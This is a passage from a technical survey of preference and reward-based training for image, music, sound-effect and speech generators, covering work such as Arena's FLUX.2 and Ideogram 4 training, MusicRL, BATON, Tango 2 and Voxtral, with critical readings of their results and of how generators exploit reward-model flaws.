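Researchers often try to correct a biased reward by adding other rewards to it. In the Janus-Pro experiment, combining HPS with the detector still produced oversaturated images. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why summing rewards fails.

The first is that prompts have different ceilings. Perhaps the best possible picture of a harbour scores 0.9 and the best picture of a plain red apple scores 0.7. Ordinary training minimizes

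$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_{k} w_k R^k(x)$$

where $R^k$ is the $k$-th reward, $w_k$ is its weight and $C$ is one target for all prompts. Once the apple is as good as it can be, only exploiting a flaw in a reward model can raise its score further. Ba and colleagues attribute the problem to the shared target, but $C$ is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. The trouble is rather that nothing in this formula makes training stop at a prompt's own ceiling, and changing the weights doesn't alter that.

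The second reason is that some reward models predict people's choices poorly. CLIP predicted them correctly 60% of the time and HPS 73%, compared with 88% for two models called ICT and HP. The comparison favours ICT and HP somewhat, because they and one of the two test datasets come from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Optimizing Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo for CLIP alone raised its CLIP score 7.3% over 400 steps, while its HPS score fell 2.8% and its HP score fell 4.4%.

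Their method sets a separate target for each prompt. The original model makes 50 pictures, and the researchers keep the scores of those that no other picture matches or beats on every reward. These scores form the Pareto front. Training then pairs new pictures' scores with points on the front so that the total change needed is smallest, and moves the scores towards those points. GPT-4o periodically checks the pictures for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In the last stage, the model trains only on the more reliable rewards and can move past the original front.

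Ba and colleagues also replaced average scores with the share of pictures that improved on every reward, since a large gain on one reward can hide losses on the rest. With the new method, 17.1% of pictures improved on all four rewards, compared with 12.4% to 13.4% for the weighted sums. Ten annotators preferred the new method's pictures to the original model's in 76% of comparisons, and to those from training on HP alone in 61%. They judged fit to the prompt and visual appeal, so their votes don't show whether the new method produced fewer malformed hands.

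By 2026 Krea had run into the same structural errors in its own training. Lee, Millon and colleagues say in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that rewarding only aesthetics and fit to the prompt could produce pictures that looked fine at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. People saw these errors easily, but general-purpose vision-language judges often missed them, so Krea trained a separate reward model to detect them, much as Hong and colleagues had done on a small scale. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar check for unrequested, garbled text.

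Krea found another source of flaws in the preference stage before reinforcement learning. DPO often made its model less likely to produce the preferred picture as well as the rejected one, which is a known weakness of that loss. As training went on, the model drifted from what it had learned from real images, and fine-grained artifacts appeared in its pictures. Krea changed the loss to limit the drift. It also split the training into two rounds, the first using mostly synthetic pairs and the second using only human judgements from its own staff, who knew the model's weaknesses.

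## FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4: training on millions of public votes

Krea relied on its own staff for the last round of preference training, whereas Arena collects votes from the public. On its website, users enter a prompt, compare images from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and Arena ranks the models by those votes. In October 2026, researchers at Arena and the University of California, Los Angeles, published *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They used about 5 million votes to train two strong open models, FLUX.2 [dev] from Black Forest Labs and Ideogram 4, and tested the results on Arena's own leaderboard.

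### Votes alone were not enough

The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 models. The researchers first removed careless voters and low-quality prompts, though they don't explain how they recognised either. They then trained a reward model on the remaining pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, starting from Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model.

During this training, they randomly shifted each image's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% and added faint noise. This should make the reward model less dependent on such surface features. Older reward models do have biases of this kind; HPS, for example, tends to score reddish pictures higher. But shifts this small may not remove a strong bias toward saturated colour.

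To train the generators, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from Arena's users and kept 1,000 others for testing. An AI filter excluded prompts that were very short, asked to edit an existing image, depended on obscure names, or weren't in English. Training on 100,000 unfiltered prompts instead lowered the win rate by 3.6 percentage points.

When the researchers trained FLUX.2 on the new reward model alone, its score kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the main automatic judge, gave the best version a win rate of 50.7% against the original FLUX.2, effectively a tie. With PickScore as the reward, the win rate was 46.1%. Ideogram 4 did far worse, with win rates of 26.6% and 33.4%. FLUX.2 increasingly left out things that the prompt asked for. The researchers attribute this to the use of a single score, which lets an attractive picture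 make up for a missing object. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports that training Janus-Pro on single rewards also led to distorted limbs and objects in its images.

### A checklist for what the prompt asks

The Arena team therefore added a reward for including what the prompt requests. The reward comes from *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study by several of the same researchers. An AI model splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions before training begins, and a vision-language model answers them for every picture. The reward is the share of yes answers.

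Some questions depend on others. One prompt asked for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, and the AI model turned it into 16 questions. If the picture has no skulls, the program also answers no to whether the skulls are tiny and whether they are part of the mandala. Without this rule, the judge might give credit for tiny skulls because the moons are tiny. A page that lacks only the skulls therefore scores 13 out of 16, or 81%.

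Ban and colleagues tested several judge models against one person, who answered 1,810 questions about 100 images. Qwen3.5-27B agreed with the person 91.9% of the time. The later study used the newer Qwen3.6-27B and averaged 18 questions per prompt. A similar error rate would mean one or two wrong answers per image, and nobody checked the questions themselves.

Ban and colleagues found that neither kind of reward could replace the other. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its checklist score by about 14%. Training it on the checklist alone raised its checklist score by 8% but did not improve its HPSv3 score or PickScore. Training FLUX.1-dev on the checklist and PickScore together raised its checklist score by 10.5%, compared with 6.8% from training on the checklist alone, and raised its PickScore by 3.5%.

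They put the rewards on a common scale before combining them. If preference scores vary widely between pictures and checklist scores hardly vary, differences in the sum of the raw scores come almost entirely from preference. The later study rescales each reward using its mean and standard deviation across the whole batch, whereas group-relative training uses those of one prompt's pictures. In the formulas below, $z$ is a reward on this scale.

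### A limit on additions, for strict prompts only

The checklist does not penalise extra objects in a picture. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but after training on preference and the checklist, FLUX.2 also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The Arena researchers suspect that this reward encourages extra objects because they make the requested ideas easier to recognise.

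They therefore added a constraint reward, which measures whether a picture avoids anything the prompt rules out or the user clearly doesn't want. An AI model wrote 26,213 questions for this purpose and labelled each prompt as strict, neutral or open. A request for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background" is strict. "Cat in red moccasins" is open, since the user leaves nearly everything to the model. The reward applies only to strict prompts, just under a third of the total.

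Restricting it in this way raised Gemini's win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% with Arena's reward model, and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore. To check the labels, two of the researchers classified 400 prompts themselves. They agreed with the AI model on whether a prompt was strict for 89.5% of them, but disagreed with its label on 20 of the 120 prompts it called strict. The constraint therefore probably still applies to some prompts that allow more freedom.

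### Cancelling the reward for a known exploit

After a first round of training with these three rewards, the researchers examined 205 cases in which FLUX.2 had failed. The model repeatedly added garbled lettering that nobody had requested, for instance on a napkin. It also repeatedly turned illustrations into photographs, even when the prompt named a storybook style.

They built a detector for each problem, again using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. The lettering detector examines one picture. The style detector compares the picture with one the original FLUX.2 made from the same prompt, because it is hard to tell from a single picture whether training has made the model more photographic. This detector runs only when the prompt specifies a non-photographic style.

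A simple approach would be to give pictures extra reward for passing the detectors, but the generator could then learn to exploit the detectors too. Instead, a detector can only veto preference reward:

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if any applicable detector finds its problem and 0 otherwise. The total reward is

$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{check}} + g\,z_{\text{constr}}$$

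where $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others.

Suppose the prompt is "a watercolour of a pianist, nothing else in the picture", and FLUX.2 makes two pictures. One looks like a film still and the other like a watercolour. The scores below are invented:

| | Film still | Watercolour |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, $z_{\text{pref}}$ | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Checklist, $z_{\text{check}}$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
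| Constraint, $z_{\text{constr}}$ | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total without the veto | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Preference after the veto | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total with the veto | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The style detector flags the film still, so $v = 1$ and its preference score becomes $1.5 - 1.5 = 0$. Its total drops from 1.7 to 0.2, and the watercolour now wins. If the film still had a preference score of −0.5, the veto would have left it unchanged.

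The training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, converts the totals into weights. It subtracts the average total for the prompt, divides by the standard deviation across the batch, and maps the result to a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average picture. If the standard deviation is 1.1 and these are the only two pictures, the film still gets 0.45 and the watercolour 0.55. With the settings used here, the loss for each picture is lowest when the model's prediction equals

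$$v_{\text{old}} + (2w - 1)(v_{\text{true}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

where $v_{\text{old}}$ is the direction from image to noise that the model predicted before the update, and $v_{\text{true}}$ is the correct direction for this picture. The watercolour therefore pulls the prediction a tenth of the way towards itself, and the film still pushes it away by the same proportion.

A veto cancels all of a picture's positive preference reward, including any it earned for good light or composition. But it can't push the preference score below average, so a flagged picture may still come out ahead on the other rewards.

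The version with vetoes had a win rate of 63.5%, well above the 52.6% for the version given extra reward for passing the detectors, but slightly below the 64.2% for the version without detectors. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of wins with vetoes, compared with 3% without detectors. The researchers don't report how often either exploit occurred after training, so it is unclear how well the vetoes suppressed them.

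The final version of FLUX.2 averages the weight changes from the run with vetoes and the run without. Its win rate was 66.0%. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run gave 64.4%, so combining different runs may have helped, but the difference is within the margin of error.

### Results with voters and automatic judges

FLUX.2 rose from 1133 ± 14 to 1202 ± 13 on Arena's leaderboard. With this 69-point gain, the new version would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the old one. If the margins are independent 95% intervals, the gain is between roughly 50 and 88 points, which corresponds to winning 57% to 62% of comparisons. The version without vetoes or averaging scored 1190, so most of the gain came from the first round of training.

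Ideogram 4's score rose from 1204 ± 4 to 1224 ± 13. By the same calculation, its gain is between about 6 and 33 points, and the new version would win about 53% of comparisons with the old one. This made it the highest-ranked open model on the leaderboard as of September 4, 2026. It remained far behind the best closed models, with OpenAI's leading model listed at 1384 in June (Arena, 2026).

Arena supplied the votes, the training prompts and the leaderboard. Voters don't know which model made a picture, so they can't deliberately favour Arena's versions. But the reward model was trained on the votes of Arena's users, and the generators on their prompts, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, with Gemini as the judge, the final FLUX.2 had a win rate of 60.1% instead of 66.0%. Adding the constraint to preference and the checklist made little difference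 on those prompts (56.3% against 55.6%).

A high rank on the public leaderboard also doesn't guarantee that a model follows its prompt closely. Ban and colleagues tested 11 closed models on 310 difficult prompts of about 430 words each. Recraft V4 came fourth on their checklist but only 29th on the leaderboard, while HunyuanImage 3.0 came tenth on the checklist and 15th on the leaderboard. The two orderings have a rank correlation of about 0.64 across the 11 models, so Ban and colleagues overstate the case somewhat when they call public rank a weak proxy for faithfulness to the prompt.

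The researchers also used two automatic judges to compare each trained FLUX.2 with the original. These are the win rates on the 1,000 test prompts, with 95% intervals of about 2.5 percentage points either way:

| Rewards used in training | Arena's model: Gemini | Arena's model: GPT-5.4 | PickScore: Gemini | PickScore: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
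| Preference and checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| The same, with the gated constraint | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two | 66.0% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

Training on the checklist without a preference reward scored about 37% with either judge. The full combinations beat the original FLUX.2 with both judges, but which preference model did better depended on the judge. With the gated constraint, Arena's reward model scored 6 points higher than PickScore when Gemini judged, and PickScore scored 5 points higher when GPT-5.4 judged. The intervals don't overlap in either case. With Arena's model, the constraint brought almost no benefit when GPT-5.4 judged.

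The two judges gave conflicting results on whether training had improved Ideogram 4. After training on Arena's preference model and the checklist, its win rate was 40.1% with Gemini as the judge and 57.9% with GPT-5.4. With the gated constraint added, the win rates were 55.3% and 62.3%. The win rate among voters was about 53%, closer to Gemini's figure. For the final FLUX.2, the win rate among voters was 60%, between Gemini's 66% and GPT-5.4's 57%.

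All the automatic win rates are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers picked the best of five checkpoints from each run using the same 1,000 prompts, and they ran each experiment only once.

### How much more votes helped

To test the value of more votes, the researchers took reward models from different points in training and used each one, with the checklist and the gated constraint, to train FLUX.2:

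| Votes the reward model had learned from | Gemini's win rate for FLUX.2 |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| All, given here as about 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The first 100,000 votes produced two-thirds of the improvement from the smallest set to the largest. The next 400,000 added almost nothing, and the last 5 million added 3 points. More votes seem to help, but with strongly diminishing returns.

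The added rewards mattered at least as much. With them, a reward model based on 10,000 votes led to a 53.7% win rate, while the model based on all the votes led to 50.7% without them. Gemini was the only judge in this comparison. GPT-5.4 preferred the versions trained with PickScore, which learned from fewer than a million choices, so the case for collecting millions of votes is weaker than it looks from the table.

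The researchers also trained FLUX.2 on 1,000 prompts with PickScore to make a version that others could reproduce. Its win rate was 61.5% according to Gemini and 60.4% according to GPT-5.4, only one or two points below the version trained on 10,000 prompts.

### Too much detail, then too little

In the published examples, each reward changed how much detail the model generated. Training on preference alone added decoration that could belong to almost any picture. Training on the checklist alone reduced detail, and some pictures lost their requested style and scenery. When the constraint applied to every prompt, one background became flat white.

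These effects follow from what each reward measures. Voters presumably often like rich pictures, so the preference model encourages richness whether or not it suits the prompt. A sparse, flat picture gets full marks on a checklist if every requested object is recognisable. The constraint actively favours sparse pictures, because an empty background can't contain anything unwanted. Similarly, penalties for invented objects taught some models that describe images to name fewer real ones.

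The gated constraint kept background detail where the prompt left room for it, but "detail" here means how much a picture contains. The study did not separately test fine structure such as fingers, skin or fabric. The Gemini and GPT-5.4 evaluations included artifacts as one part of overall quality, alongside realism and aesthetics, and the leaderboard records only which picture voters preferred.

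Fine detail is harder to judge from these results because the reward models scored smaller pictures than the final ones. During training, both generators made pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, while the final pictures were 1,024 by 1,024. A pianist's hand that is 60 pixels wide in a final picture would be about 30 pixels wide at the training resolution. Training might still have improved or worsened such details, but the researchers did not test this, and neither detector checks for malformed hands.

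Lettering is the one kind of fine detail with its own reward, and only Ideogram 4 received it, after the researchers found that training could badly damage the model's text. A vision-language model transcribes the picture without seeing the prompt, and a program compares the result with the text that the prompt asked for:

$$0.5 \times \text{exact match} + 0.3 \times \text{similarity} + 0.2 \times \text{share of words found}$$

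Suppose a sign should read "Piano Lessons" but reads "Piano Lesons". The exact match scores 0, the similarity is about 0.96 and one of the two words is correct, so the reward is about 0.39. The same sign would score about 0.92 under the lettering reward in Flow-GRPO. A single wrong letter therefore lowers the reward far more here than in Flow-GRPO, which probably reflects how a user would feel about a misspelt sign.

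### What other developers report

Other developers also divide human judgement into several rewards. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), an early account from ByteDance, describes a collection of 1 million prompts and annotation that covered prompt matching, lettering and aesthetics. For *Z-Image* (2025), a 6-billion-parameter open model, raters clicked on each element of the prompt that was missing from a picture, and the reward model learned to predict the share of elements that were satisfied. This resembles Arena's checklist, except that people supplied the answers. Its developers say that combining rewards for realism, aesthetics and following instructions worked much better than a single reward, but they give no figures.

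Some developers deal with clear errors before matters of taste. Z-Image's developers first used DPO on lettering and object counts, with pairs that AI models proposed and people checked. They then used group-relative training on the combined rewards. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes DPO against distorted structures and artifacts, followed by group-relative training for aesthetics and prompt matching. The developers then used SRPO, which subtracts one reward score from another, to correct oversaturation, inconsistent lighting and poor skin texture. Over 100 professional evaluators compared the finished model with its predecessor and rivals, but they did not compare it before and after each stage, so their preferences don't show which kind of feedback helped.

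Developers disagree on whether people should compare pictures or score them one at a time. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, trained one reward model on pairwise choices and another on separate scores from 1 to 5. The second model gives a probability to each possible score $s$ and returns the average:

$$R = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,p(s)$$

If the reward model gives a picture a 10% chance of scoring 3, a 60% chance of scoring 4 and a 30% chance of scoring 5, the reward is the weighted average, 4.2. Xu and colleagues report that training the generator on this reward produced finer texture and fewer artifacts. They argue that a score records how good a picture is, which a comparison with another picture does not.

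The experiment doesn't isolate that difference, though. Annotators who gave scores rated structural errors and artifacts separately from general quality, while those who compared pairs put fit to the prompt first, then distortion, texture and beauty. The advantage may therefore come from asking about artifacts directly, as RichHF-18K did, rather than from using scores. The evidence is also only example pictures, with no count of artifacts. On a related question, *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) cites earlier work that favors pairs, suggesting that a reward model gives better feedback when it sees two pictures at once during training.

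Choosing a reward model is also difficult. *Wan-Image* (2026) used annotators trained in aesthetics, but found that a reward model could predict held-out labels from the same collection and still be a poor guide for training a generator. A more varied test set was built to choose between reward models. The paper reports that feedback improved a win score by 15% to 50% over the model before it, but does not explain who judged the pictures.

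In the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), Xu and colleagues describe separate human preference datasets for different qualities. The reward for portraits covers anatomy, skin and hair, and explicitly checks for the wrong number of fingers. Training on all 40 denoising steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations, so they switched to a selection of mostly early steps, which set the layout and are harder to exploit.

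That choice could have limited any gain in texture, since fine detail forms late. The trained model's arena rating still rose by 91 points for photorealistic pictures, compared with 78 overall. Xu and colleagues take this partly as a sign of better fine detail. But voters in that category judged whole pictures, so better composition or lighting could also explain much of the rise.

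## MusicRL: learning from listeners' choices between music clips

Arena's voters can compare two pictures at a glance, but listeners have to play music clips one after the other. Google DeepMind collected about 300,000 such comparisons from people using MusicLM, its text-to-music model. Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) used them in *MusicRL*, which they describe as the first application of RLHF to music generation. They trained one version of MusicLM on automatic rewards, one on users' choices, and one on the automatic rewards and then the choices. MusicLM is now obsolete, but comparing these versions shows what listeners' choices added.

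### Automatic rewards first

MusicLM produces music as a sequence of audio tokens, and in these experiments each clip lasted 30 seconds. The first version, MusicRL-R, was trained on two rewards. One used MuLan, which compares music with text as CLIP compares images with text, to measure how well a clip fit the prompt. The other automatically predicted the rating from 1 to 5 that people would give a clip's sound quality. The predictor was trained on clips that had each been scored by three raters, who were told to judge only the sound and not the music.

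The researchers rescaled quality to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 4 became 0.75, and combined it with the MuLan score. Training raised average quality from 3.5 to 4.4 and the MuLan score from 0.58 to 0.71. Training on quality alone raised it to 4.6. After about 10,000 steps, however, a reward model based on users' choices began to score the music lower, an early sign of reward hacking.

### 300,000 choices from users

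The choices came from a public website, AI Test Kitchen. A user entered a prompt, received two 20-second clips, and could award a trophy to one. The site gave no instructions about what to listen for, and the researchers kept only choices by users who had played both clips. They then trained a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, starting from MusicLM's weights. A reward model trained from scratch did no better than chance.

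The reward model predicted the user's choice on 60% of 15,000 unseen pairs of clips. The researchers' own choices also matched the users' on 60% of 156 pairs. For text summaries, the comparable agreement rate in an OpenAI dataset was 73% to 77%. If listeners' tastes split 60 to 40 on a typical pair of clips, no reward model could exceed 60%, but careless choices would produce the same figure.

MusicRL-U was trained on the user reward alone for 2,000 steps. MusicRL-RU started from MusicRL-R and was trained on the user reward for another 1,000 steps. Training on all three rewards at once worked less well. The model began to exploit the user reward in under 2,000 steps, while the other two rewards needed around 10,000 to take full effect, and the researchers suspect this difference explains the worse result.

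### What the raters preferred

For the final test, the researchers wrote 101 prompts across many genres. Three raters, all with over six years' experience of listening to varied styles, heard each pair of clips. They gave each clip one score from 1 to 5 that covered fit to the prompt, sound quality and overall appeal. Each comparison therefore had 303 ratings:

| Comparison | Win rate for the first model, without ties |
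|---|---|
| MusicRL-R against MusicLM | 83% |
| MusicRL-U against MusicLM | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU against MusicLM | 87% |
| MusicRL-RU against MusicRL-R | 66% |
| MusicRL-RU against MusicRL-U | 62% |

MusicRL-R's 83% win rate looks larger because it leaves out ties. With ties included, it won 65% of comparisons, tied 22% and lost 13%. The average scores were 3.07 for MusicLM, 3.54 for both MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U, and 3.82 for MusicRL-RU. Training only on the large set of listeners' choices, as MusicRL-U did, worked about as well as training on two automatic rewards, as MusicRL-R did. The choices also improved a model already trained on those rewards. Extra training time probably doesn't explain that improvement, since the researchers picked MusicRL-R's best checkpoint from a run twice as long.

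### What the choices captured

The automatic rewards predicted users' choices poorly. Users chose the clip with the higher MuLan score 51.6% of the time and the clip with the higher quality score 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the prompt from the reward model's input did not noticeably reduce its accuracy, but limiting it to three or five seconds of audio reduced its accuracy from 60% to 56%. Cideron and colleagues conclude that users responded to something beyond fit to the prompt and sound quality, which they call musicality, or general pleasantness.

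MusicRL never measured musicality directly, though, and its tests leave other explanations open. Both clips in a pair came from the same prompt and may have fitted it about equally well. If so, fit could not have decided many choices, even if users cared about it. The test with shorter excerpts assumes that sound quality stays constant throughout a clip, but a five-second excerpt would also leave out a burst of distortion after 12 seconds. Even with five-second excerpts, the reward model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing.

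The final ratings can't settle the matter, because each combined three qualities in a single number. The raters were also different people from the users, who had judged clips from a different version of MusicLM.

### Missing and misplaced sounds: BATON and Tango 2

Sound effects are easier to judge than music in one respect, since a listener can check whether every requested sound is present and in the right order. Two projects from 2024 tried to correct missing or misordered sounds in TANGO, a diffusion model that generates short clips from text. One used human labels, and the other built its preference pairs automatically.

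For *BATON* (Liao, Han and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 962 prompts that each combined two or three sounds, and TANGO made five clips for each prompt. Annotators marked 2,763 of the clips as matching the prompt or not, and could skip unclear ones. Of the clips they checked for missing sounds, 28% failed, as did 59% of those they checked for order.

BATON does not use DPO. A reward model learned to predict the annotators' labels, and its prediction $r$ then weighted TANGO's ordinary denoising loss:

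$$r(c,x)\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is the clip, and the other symbols are the same as for Diffusion-DPO. A clip with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. The model learns little from bad clips, but unlike DPO, this loss does not push the model away from them. A second term, the usual loss on TANGO's original training data, limits drift.

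*Tango 2* (Majumder, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) used Diffusion-DPO on 15,025 pairs of clips that no person had judged. For many pairs, GPT-4 slightly altered a prompt, for example by replacing race cars with bicycles or moving the sound of a sewing machine from after a man's voice to before it. TANGO generated a clip from each prompt, and the clip from the altered prompt became the rejected output for the original one. Other pairs came from several clips of the same prompt. The researchers kept a pair only if CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound, scored the preferred clip higher by a moderate margin, because there was little to learn from clips that were too similar, and the rejected clip was too obviously bad when they differed too much.

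Listeners rated both projects' clips from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | TANGO | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BATON, two sounds: fit to prompt | 3.70 | 4.42 |
| BATON, two sounds: sound quality | 4.05 | 4.55 |
| BATON, three sounds in order: fit to prompt | 3.83 | 4.41 |
| BATON, three sounds in order: sound quality | 4.15 | 4.68 |
| Tango 2, all prompts: fit to prompt | 3.77 | 4.07 |
| Tango 2, all prompts: sound quality | 3.81 | 3.99 |
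| Tango 2, prompts that specify order or timing: fit to prompt | 3.67 | 3.99 |

BATON's gains are larger, but the prompts and listeners differed, so the table doesn't show that human labels worked better. To test whether the feedback mattered, Liao and colleagues trained on the same clips with and without the reward weights. On prompts with three sounds, the CLAP score rose from 35.9% to 37.5% without the weights and to 41.9% with them, so most of the gain came from the feedback rather than the extra data. However, the reward model was built on CLAP's own encoders, which biases the CLAP score somewhat in BATON's favor.

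On a separate benchmark that directly measured the order of sounds, Tango 2's error rate fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. Its score for starting and stopping sounds at the requested times improved more, from 0.58 to 0.61, but it became slightly worse at getting their duration right. Listeners evidently thought the clips matched the prompts better, but better ordering can explain little of that improvement.

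Later projects replaced CLAP, which gives one overall similarity score, with judges that can check separate sounds. *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following via Fine-Grained Feedback from Audio-Aware Large Language Models* (2026) describes preference pairs based on an AI model's checks of which sounds are present and in what order. *Resonate* (2026) applies GRPO with a similar judge. In *Crossfeed* (2026), one model both generates and scores the audio, and the preferred clip in a pair must score at least as high as the other on both relevance and quality. All three rely on automatic judgements during training.

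### Preference training for music since MusicRL

Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-FlowDPO*, also replaced listeners with automatic scores. Their flow-matching model made 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts. Three models scored the clips for fit to the prompt, production quality and consistency. The consistency score measures how confidently a model trained on music can assign each moment to a familiar type of sound. In each pair, one clip beat the other on all three scores, and by a wide margin on at least one. This produced 90,000 pairs for DPO.

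Silence and noise also scored highly for consistency, so the researchers set an upper limit on that score. It was still useful for rhythm. Training only on fit to the prompt increased the variation in tempo between short sections of a clip from 7.8 to 8.4 beats per minute, while training on all three scores reduced it to 6.0.

People supplied the final test, with five annotators for each of 100 pairs. The table gives wins minus losses against the same model before DPO, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

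| Question | 400-million-parameter model | 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 25 ± 12 | 17 ± 10 |
| Sound quality | 12 ± 12 | 43 ± 11 |
| Fit to prompt | 24 ± 12 | 2 ± 9 |
| Musicality | 20 ± 12 | 17 ± 10 |

Automatic scores can evidently improve music in ways listeners notice, including its musicality. This may be partly because the production-quality score, like MusicRL's, came from a model trained on human ratings.

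Some developers still ask people directly which clips they prefer. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a song generator for which music experts ranked four clips for each of about 2,000 combinations of description and lyrics. The developers kept the pair with the largest gap from each group and used these pairs for DPO. An automatic musicality score then rose from 5.64 to 5.75 out of 10, production quality from 8.27 to 8.39, and similarity to the description from 0.416 to 0.447. These gains are small, and no listening test compared the model before and after DPO. The finished model scored 1105 in a public arena with blind votes, fourth among the systems listed, but that result reflects the whole system, not just DPO.

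The *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate human preferences for musicality, accurate lyrics and fit to the prompt, with a reward model for each. The developers used DPO first, because it trains the generator at every noise level, and then ReFL, which passes gradients back from the reward model. They found that ReFL concentrates on fine detail but is more prone to reward hacking. *LeVo* (2025) uses preference pairs built partly automatically for the same three qualities. Its developers trained a separate copy of the model for each quality and blended the copies' weights.

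Researchers can now also reuse human choices. *TuneJury* (2026) presents an open reward model that draws on four collections of human judgements released in 2025. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) reports that this model, after training on about 22,000 pairs, predicted 70.3% of unseen choices. This is well above the 60% in MusicRL, though the pairs may have been easier to tell apart. Despite its title, the second paper used only CLAP to choose the winners for its DPO stage. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) also relies on automatic scores, ranking six clips per prompt against a rubric and pairing each of the best two with each of the worst two.

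### Sound that matches a video

Sound added to a silent video must also match its timing, so that a footstep is heard when the foot lands. For *HarmoniDPO*, Peng and Zhang (2026) started from Tango 2 and added information about the video. No person chose any of the training pairs, although they write of aligning the sound with human preferences. In the main version, the model generated eight clips for each video. The best and worst clips, based on automatic scores for match to the video, match to a text description and sound quality, became a preference pair. The model produced new pairs as it trained, using 4,500 videos.

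They also changed the DPO loss to take account of how far apart the two clips' scores were:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta - \lambda\,[R(y_w) - R(y_l)]\big)$$

$\Delta$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the ordinary loss, $R$ is the combined score, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $\lambda$ times the score gap is 1, the loss starts at 1.31 instead of 0.69 and falls to 0.69 only when $\Delta$ reaches 1. The model therefore has to separate two clips further when their scores differ more. MM-RLHF raised $\beta$ for clearer preferences with a similar aim.

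The score for match to the video rose from 12.5 to 13.3, and the CLAP score rose from 28.4 to 31.8, although CLAP was also used for part of the reward. Eight people from the researchers' laboratory gave the trained model 3.95 out of 5 for relevance to the video and 3.92 for quality. The model started 32.5% of sounds at the right moment, compared with 28.5% for the best rival system. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because HarmoniDPO also processes the video differently from its rivals.

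Two related projects also used automatic scores to create their pairs. In *V2A-DPO*, Chan, Gang and colleagues (2026) combined measures of meaning, timing and sound quality to train two existing video-to-audio models, Frieren and MMAudio. *JavisDiT++* (2026) describes about 25,000 pairs for a model that generates video and sound together. Its developers added real recordings to the candidates and separately scored the sound, the picture and how well they matched.

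A better timing score doesn't guarantee a result that people prefer. *SyncReward* (2026) compares several rewards for training LTX-2.3, which generates video with sound. One of them was Synchformer, an existing measure of timing. Training with it produced the lowest timing error by that kind of measure, but people much preferred the results from SyncReward, a reward designed to agree with human ratings of synchronisation. SyncReward led the next-best reward by 12.1 points in human preference after training, and by 11.1 points when the researchers used the rewards only to pick the best of 16 finished clips.

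## Voxtral and Step-Audio-AQAA: feedback for models that listen and speak

Speech, unlike music, can be transcribed into text that keeps most of what an answer depends on. Developers can therefore reuse reward models built for text if they are willing to ignore the sound. Two models from 2025 illustrate this. Voxtral, from the French company Mistral AI, takes in audio and answers in text, while Step-Audio-AQAA, from the Chinese company StepFun, answers speech with speech.

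### Voxtral: a transcript in place of the recording

Voxtral comes in two versions, Mini (4.7 billion parameters) and Small (24.3 billion), and accepts recordings of up to 40 minutes. *Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary DPO with an online version, both applied after the imitation stage. In online DPO, the current model generates two answers to each request and a reward model ranks them, so the pairs stay on-policy as the model changes.

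Voxtral answers from the audio, but its reward model works only on text, so the developers replace the audio with a transcript before the reward model scores the conversation. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model received both the images and text about them. A transcript is at least a fuller substitute for audio than a few captions are for an image, since it should contain every spoken word.

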